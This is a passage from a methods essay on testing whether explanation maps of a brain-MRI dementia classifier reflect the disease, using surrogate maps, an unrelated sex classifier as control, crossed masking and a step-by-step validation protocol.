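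For an explanation map, the surrogate maps of Burt and colleagues are a more useful test than redrawing patients. They show whether an equally smooth but arbitrary pattern would match as well. Redrawing patients shows whether the match would remain with other patients, and a map could easily pass that test but fail the surrogate one.

### Combining surrogates with the unrelated classifier

Surrogate maps are unrealistic because their patches can fall anywhere and need not follow the ventricles or the folds of the cortex, so even a sex map might match the reference better than most surrogates do. But researchers can generate thousands of surrogates without training a network. The two controls work best together, when surrogates are used to test how much better the dementia map matches the reference than the sex map does, rather than only how well the dementia map matches it.

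The arithmetic is simple if the researcher first standardises all three maps within the brain, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $d_i$, $c_i$ and $g_i$ are the standardised scores of voxel $i$ in the dementia, sex and reference maps, then

$$r_D - r_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (d_i - c_i)\, g_i$$

The lead depends only on the difference between the dementia and sex maps. A researcher can therefore make 1,000 surrogates of this difference map, compute the lead from each, and count how many leads are at least as large as the real map's. If four are, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.005, because the real map is counted too.

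BrainSMASH can be too lenient with smooth maps, so a p-value just below 0.05 would not be convincing. With several unrelated labels, the researcher can check how lenient it is by running the same test on pairs of control maps, such as those for sex and handedness. If one unrelated label often has a significant lead over another, the threshold is too loose for these maps.

An individual patient's explanation map may be poor even when the average map is good. The simple permutation-based intermodal correspondence (SPICE) test, one of the tests that Wang, Peng and colleagues analyse, could help with this. It correlates two maps from the same person, averages the correlations over everyone, and compares the result with the average for randomly paired people. In dementia, it could show whether a patient's explanation map matches that patient's own tissue loss better than someone else's. The sex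 classifier would still be needed as a control, because its maps may also follow the outline of each patient's enlarged ventricles.

### Keeping the two models comparable

The models being compared should differ only in the label they were trained on, because no statistical test can correct for other differences between them. The table lists what should be kept equal and what may happen if it is not.

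| Keep equal | Likely effect of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Scans | Differences in scanners or skull-stripping look like differences between the labels |
| Network design | One map is blurrier than the other, which alone can change its score |
| Starting weights | If only the dementia model starts from an age network, signs of ageing add to its lead |
| Tuning | A poorly tuned control learns fewer general features and is easier to beat |
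| Accuracy | A control that barely learned its task is little better than an untrained network |
| Map processing | Deleting negative relevance can remove the evidence for one class |
| People and networks averaged | Selecting patients by one model's success favours that model, and averaging more networks removes more noise |

In the dementia study, Leonardsen and colleagues made every dementia map with a network that had not seen the patient, but they trained the sex classifier on only one of the five splits. If that one classifier made all the sex maps, about 420 of the 697 patients were in its training data. Networks can respond to details memorised from their training scans, so those patients' maps may reflect less of what the classifier learned about sex in general. Training five sex classifiers on the same five splits would solve this and also make the number of networks in the average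 the same for both labels.

It is hard to make the two classifiers equally accurate. The sex classifier was more accurate than the dementia classifier, perhaps because it could use head size. Stopping its training early would lower its AUC to match, but could leave a network that had learned only head size. It is probably better to rescale the scans so that all heads are the same size, train both models in the same way and report both accuracies, even if they differ.

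The best settings for a dementia classifier may not suit a sex classifier, so giving each the same small search over settings is fairer than giving both the same settings. The researcher must choose the settings by accuracy on validation scans, because choosing them by how well the map matches the reference would bias the comparison toward the desired answer.

### Crossed masking

The dementia study's masking test was partly circular because it evaluated all the maps only on the dementia classifier. A crossed test would also run the masked scans through the sex classifier.

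Yang and Kim ran a crossed test of this kind by removing objects and scenes from photographs, but they knew where the objects were. With brain scans, researchers have to use the explanation maps to choose which regions to remove.

The next table shows two invented outcomes. The numbers are AOPC values, calculated from the probability that each classifier gives to the correct answer.

| Noise placed by | Dementia classifier | Sex classifier, if the two use separate regions | Sex classifier, if they share regions |
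|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia map | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Sex map | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The dementia classifier's results are the same in both outcomes, so testing that classifier alone cannot distinguish them. When the regions are separate, each map harms its own classifier most. The dementia map lowers the sex classifier's performance by only 19% as much as the sex map does (0.04/0.21), so the regions it highlights matter for dementia but hardly at all for sex.

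With shared regions, the figure is 90% (0.19/0.21). The dementia map highlights areas that both classifiers depend on, perhaps the edges of the ventricles. These areas may still contain real signs of dementia, because two classifiers can use different features of the same structure. But the map is no longer evidence that the dementia classifier relies on regions specific to its task.

The sex classifier might also hardly react to either map, because head size is visible all around the edge of the brain and 20 cubes of noise covering about 1% of the image cannot hide it. The test would then be uninformative, and the researcher would need to use a different label or rescale the heads. Adding randomly placed cubes would also show how much the noise itself disturbs each model. Both models need the same training with noisy boxes. Otherwise, the model trained without them may fail simply because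 the scans look strange.

Crossed masking can show that each map is faithful to its own model and that the two models depend on different places, but not that the dementia model depends on the disease. If that model used a shortcut that predicts only the diagnosis, masking the regions in the dementia map would still worsen the dementia classifier's performance but not the sex classifier's, which is the pattern expected when the models use separate regions. Each map is also still tested on the model it came from. Testing the dementia map on a second dementia classifier, trained on other people at other hospitals, would reduce this circularity, unless the datasets shared a shortcut.

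### The same subtraction in language research

Researchers who study language models faced a similar problem some years earlier. To find out whether a model represents parts of speech, they train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise nouns and verbs from the numbers the model computes for each word. But an accurate probe may use those numbers only to identify each word, having learned during its own training which words are nouns and which are verbs.

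Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The language model could not have represented these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{score on the real task} - \text{score on the control task}$$

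Subtracting the control's accuracy changed the ranking of two layers in ELMo, a language model from 2018. Probes recognised parts of speech slightly better from the first layer than from the second, but probes on the second layer were considerably more selective, meaning that their accuracy exceeded the control's by a wider margin.

The dementia study's lead, 0.64 − 0.41, is the same kind of subtraction but uses a different control. Hewitt and Liang's random labels have no real pattern behind them, so they are closer to shuffled diagnoses than to sex labels.

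How to interpret selectivity depends on the highest correlation a map could reach. A lead of 0.23 is modest if a perfect map would correlate with the reference at 1, but large if it could reach only 0.70. One could estimate this limit by randomly splitting the 124 articles behind the reference map into two halves and building a map from each. If these two maps correlate at only 0.70, an explanation map that correlates at 0.64 with one of them has little room to improve.

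### A protocol

It is better to choose the minimum lead before training any network, because a researcher who has seen the scores can easily find a reason why the lead is large enough. Two scores can guide the choice. The score of an untrained network's map gives a rough idea of what the controls will score. A voxel-by-voxel comparison of tissue volume between the patients and healthy people in the dataset gives a map of the disease without a classifier. If these two maps correlate with the reference at 0.40 and 0.65, a good explanation map might lead the controls by about 0.25, and a minimum of 0.10 would be reasonable. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the steps below.

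1. Record the labels, the reference map, the score and the minimum lead. Calculate the score from brain voxels only.
2. Check with a positive control that the explanation method can find a known signal in this kind of scan.
3. Balance five unrelated labels against the diagnosis. Train classifiers for dementia and for each label on the same five splits, with four runs per split. This makes 120 networks, as many as the dementia study's search for settings, plus any search for new ones.
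4. Drop any label that the classifiers cannot learn from the patients' scans, before looking at its maps.
5. Make maps of the evidence for the predicted class, using only networks that have not seen the patient. Average over the same patients and the same number of networks for every label.
6. Calculate the lead over each control and over their average, with an interval that includes the variation between labels. Test the lead with surrogate maps.
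7. Run the crossed masking test.

With the spreads assumed earlier, five labels with four runs each would give an interval of about 0.10 on either side of the average lead, before allowing for variation in the dementia map. A lead of 0.23 would support the map, because its interval, from 0.13 to 0.33, would be entirely above the minimum. A lead of 0.15 would be inconclusive, because its interval would extend down to 0.05, and the researcher would need more labels.

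A lead of −0.02 would count against the map, because the lead's interval would end at 0.08, below the minimum. The map's match with the known disease regions would then be no reason to think the classifier had learned the disease. A larger lead should count for much less if the surrogates often produce one of the same size, or if noise placed using the dementia map harms the control classifiers almost as much as noise placed using their own maps.
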